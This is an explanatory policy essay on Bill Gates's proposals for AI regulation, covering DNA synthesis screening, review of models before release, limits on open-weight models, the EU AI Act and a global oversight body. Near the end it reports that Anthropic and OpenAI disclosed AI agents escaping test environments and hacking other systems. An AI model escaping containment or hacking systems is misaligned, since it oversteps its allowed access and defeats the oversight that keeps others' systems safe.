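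In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI urged Congress in an open letter to make DNA screening compulsory. This was easy for them to ask, because DNA companies would do the work and AI companies would face no new limits. But NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that major American DNA suppliers have also endorsed rules for the whole market. Suppliers that screen orders now have to compete with suppliers that don't.

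The White House introduced a partial measure on 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline. Under the new policy, anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the government's standards agency, NIST, has checked. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These must not run any job the screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

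These penalties are real, but they would not deter the terrorist groups Gates is worried about, which have no federal grants to lose. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a later president could rewrite the policy.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would close much of this gap by requiring the Commerce Department to write screening rules for companies that sell DNA. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it early in 2026, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Congress had passed neither by early December. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two bills and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

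In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds unusually wide support for such a law from both parties and industry, but names gridlock in Congress as one of the main obstacles. Hopkins also argues that an American rule could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen their orders to keep their American customers. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey also expected a large benefit from mandatory screening combined with safeguards on AI models.

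### Reviewing models before release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so any rule governing one has to take effect beforehand. Gates has gradually moved towards this conclusion. In January he identified the danger but didn't propose a response. In August he told GeekWire that governments should monitor any model able to design new molecules, including free ones, and that the rules should prevent a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. TechSpot reported that he also wanted mandatory review of such models and international standards for restricting them.

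However, people can strip monitoring out of a model they have downloaded, so it can't do what Gates asked of it. In December he proposed rules that would work better. According to Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, he would prohibit companies from releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. He would also require companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and give regulators the power to enforce restrictions. The evaluations would focus on biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026). Companies would also have to report serious incidents, according to Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*.

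For the most capable models, this amounts to a ban on open weights, which would hurt scientists and poor countries. How much it would hurt them depends on which models Congress covers. A rule based on general ability could restrict a chatbot that a health ministry wants to adapt, yet exempt a small model that designs proteins. A rule based on dangerous biological skills would fit Gates's worry better, and it could still allow open models whose developers removed the dangerous material from the training data.

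American policy so far relies on voluntary testing. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order forbids turning the programme into a licensing requirement. Gates complained to GeekWire that he couldn't tell what limit the tests were checking for or what officials would do if a model exceeded it, and he called the programme "empty". That is a bit harsh, because outside testing can find faults even when nobody can block a release. SecureBio found one in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed it. But a company that disliked the results could release its model anyway.

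The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. An auditor could examine how Meta or Nvidia decides to release an open model. But none of the six companies is Chinese, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

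Of the three, only the European Union has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Above that threshold, developers of both open and closed models have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

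| Measure | Binding? | What developers do | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's December proposal | Yes, if Congress passes it | Share safety evaluations before release | No release of powerful models with removable safeguards |
| June executive order | No | Submit top models for testing | Officials can test them but not stop them |
| White House Accord | No | Form safety teams and hire auditors | Covers only the companies that signed |
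| EU AI Act | Yes | Test for serious risks and reduce them | Full duties above the training threshold |

The European rules have two weaknesses against bioterrorism. Most specialised biology models are trained with far less computing than the threshold, so the stricter duties do not apply to them. Developers also do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model later, which works if the model runs on the company's own servers but not if thousands of people have already downloaded it. Gates's proposal for open models is therefore much stricter than anything now in force in Europe or America.

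### A national office and a global body

Gates argued in August that today's institutions were not designed for a technology that spreads so fast and affects so much of life. He wanted national leaders to regularly bring together economists, technologists, employers and workers to find out where existing institutions were failing. Each country would then have a body that could set priorities across its agencies.

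Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who questioned Gates's remedies to ABC News, thinks the existing agencies are enough. He has a good case for many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already knows how to judge a medical device, while a new AI office would have to learn. Gates in effect replied in December, when he wrote that spreading responsibility over several departments makes it hard to hold any of them to account. His argument is strongest for general-purpose models, because the same model may give medical advice, write computer code and answer questions about viruses, and no American agency can stop its release. The two men may not disagree much in practice, since Gates now asks for an office in the executive branch to direct the agencies, which would leave the medical regulators in place.

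Gates wants a global body because even a country with good rules "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (*Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*, Washington Examiner). His three models are nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone agreements, which work in quite different ways.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that none of a country's nuclear material is missing because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make. An AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing. Inspectors could instead count the chips in large data centres, which would help them find out who is able to train a new frontier model. This would not help them find someone running an older model at home.

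In aviation, a United Nations agency sets common safety standards and each country applies them to its own airlines. The agency audits the countries, and other governments put pressure on those whose oversight falls short. The United States, for instance, stops those countries' airlines from adding American routes. An AI body could likewise certify countries, and members could refuse to buy AI services from countries without a certificate. This would matter a great deal to companies that sell AI, but it might not influence people who give it away.

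The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further and phased out most of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in them with outsiders and paid poorer members to switch, and eventually every country joined. Agreement was easier because manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model, so a treaty against more capable models would be far harder to agree on. A narrow treaty against releasing models with the most dangerous knowledge of virology would be closer to the ozone case, because nearly every user could do without that knowledge.

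OpenAI's founders proposed a global AI agency equivalent to the nuclear agency in 2023, and the UN's secretary-general backed the idea. Less than a year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many kinds of problem for too many kinds of actor. This is a serious objection to one body that handles jobs, elections and pathogens, but it has less force against separate agreements that each have their own purpose. The three models Gates chose came about through separate agreements of this kind.

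The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is also a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it that year and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Any agreement on AI and biology would need a way to check that members were complying, which is harder to do with software than with a factory.

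The global body may also come too late to prevent the first serious harm. Gates wrote in August that building the framework would take years, and in December that AI's problems "may cause significant harm in the next few years". If he is right about both, national laws and DNA screening would have to cover the time before the body exists.

### Washington, China and the pace of AI

Gates addressed his plan to Congress, but the president can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China.

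Someone who shares Trump's view could fairly object that officials know less about AI than the companies do, and that strict rules tend to favour large firms with plenty of lawyers. The second objection could be made to Gates's position. Fried reports that Gates explicitly endorsed proposals from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Both companies' closed models would gain customers if Congress banned open rivals. The proposals could still be right, but Congress has reason to seek advice from others as well.

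The administration's opposition to regulation has exceptions, such as its DNA policy, which includes inspections, technical standards and heavy penalties. Officials seem willing to accept strict rules when they see a specific security threat, so a narrow law on biological risks has a better chance of passing than all seven of Gates's steps at once.

The harder objection is that if only American companies had to hold back their open models, a terrorist could download a Chinese one, and American developers would have lost business for nothing. Gates's answer is to negotiate an international framework that includes China, at least on cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The two governments share an interest in this, since a contagious virus would kill people in both countries whoever released it. But each would suspect the other of using the rules to catch up or get ahead. Today's Chinese models are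 also already on computers all over the world, so an agreement could cover only future releases.

The letter doesn't discuss slowing AI down. By August, Gates was saying that he would probably support a credible plan to do so, but he didn't expect one. He told GeekWire that people in the industry say, "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too". No company wants to go first, because its rivals would take its customers. Governments could make all the companies slow down together, but they face the same problem with one another.

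He went a little further in December, when he wrote to Congress that preparing "would be a lot easier if the technology were advancing at a slower pace", though the seven steps he proposed don't include a pause. Others asked for one that week. Fried notes that Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate halt to developing and deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.

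Reviewing AI models before release wouldn't slow the technology much. If a company finishes a better model every three months and each review takes 30 days, the public gets every model a month late, but new models still come out three months apart, and the company's researchers keep working during the review. The review is useful mainly as a last chance to stop a dangerous release.

A real slowdown would need limits on training. These can be enforced for now, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which few companies make. Enforcement would get harder each year as algorithms improve. One estimate is that better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that needs 90,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in two years, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Gates's doubt about a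 slowdown is reasonable, but it is mostly a doubt about whether governments will agree to one. He is less convincing if he means that a slowdown is technically impossible.

### What was in place by December 2026

Gates had wanted people to spend 2026 preparing. With three weeks of the year left, the United States had no law requiring anyone to test an AI model before releasing it. The six companies in the White House Accord had until 31 December to form their safety teams and hire auditors. The minimum standards for their internal controls weren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before they knew what to measure the companies against.

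The DNA policy will not be in full force until October 2027. If the present Congress does not pass the two screening bills before it ends on 3 January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would test how effective the EU's powers are. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such experiments because it exempts research. If that argument succeeds, the EU would have the least control over a model before its release, when a dangerous one is easiest to stop.

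When Gates published the letter, no global body had the power to inspect AI systems. The UN had created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel could only assess evidence. Gates asked for progress with China by the time Trump hosts the 2027 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.
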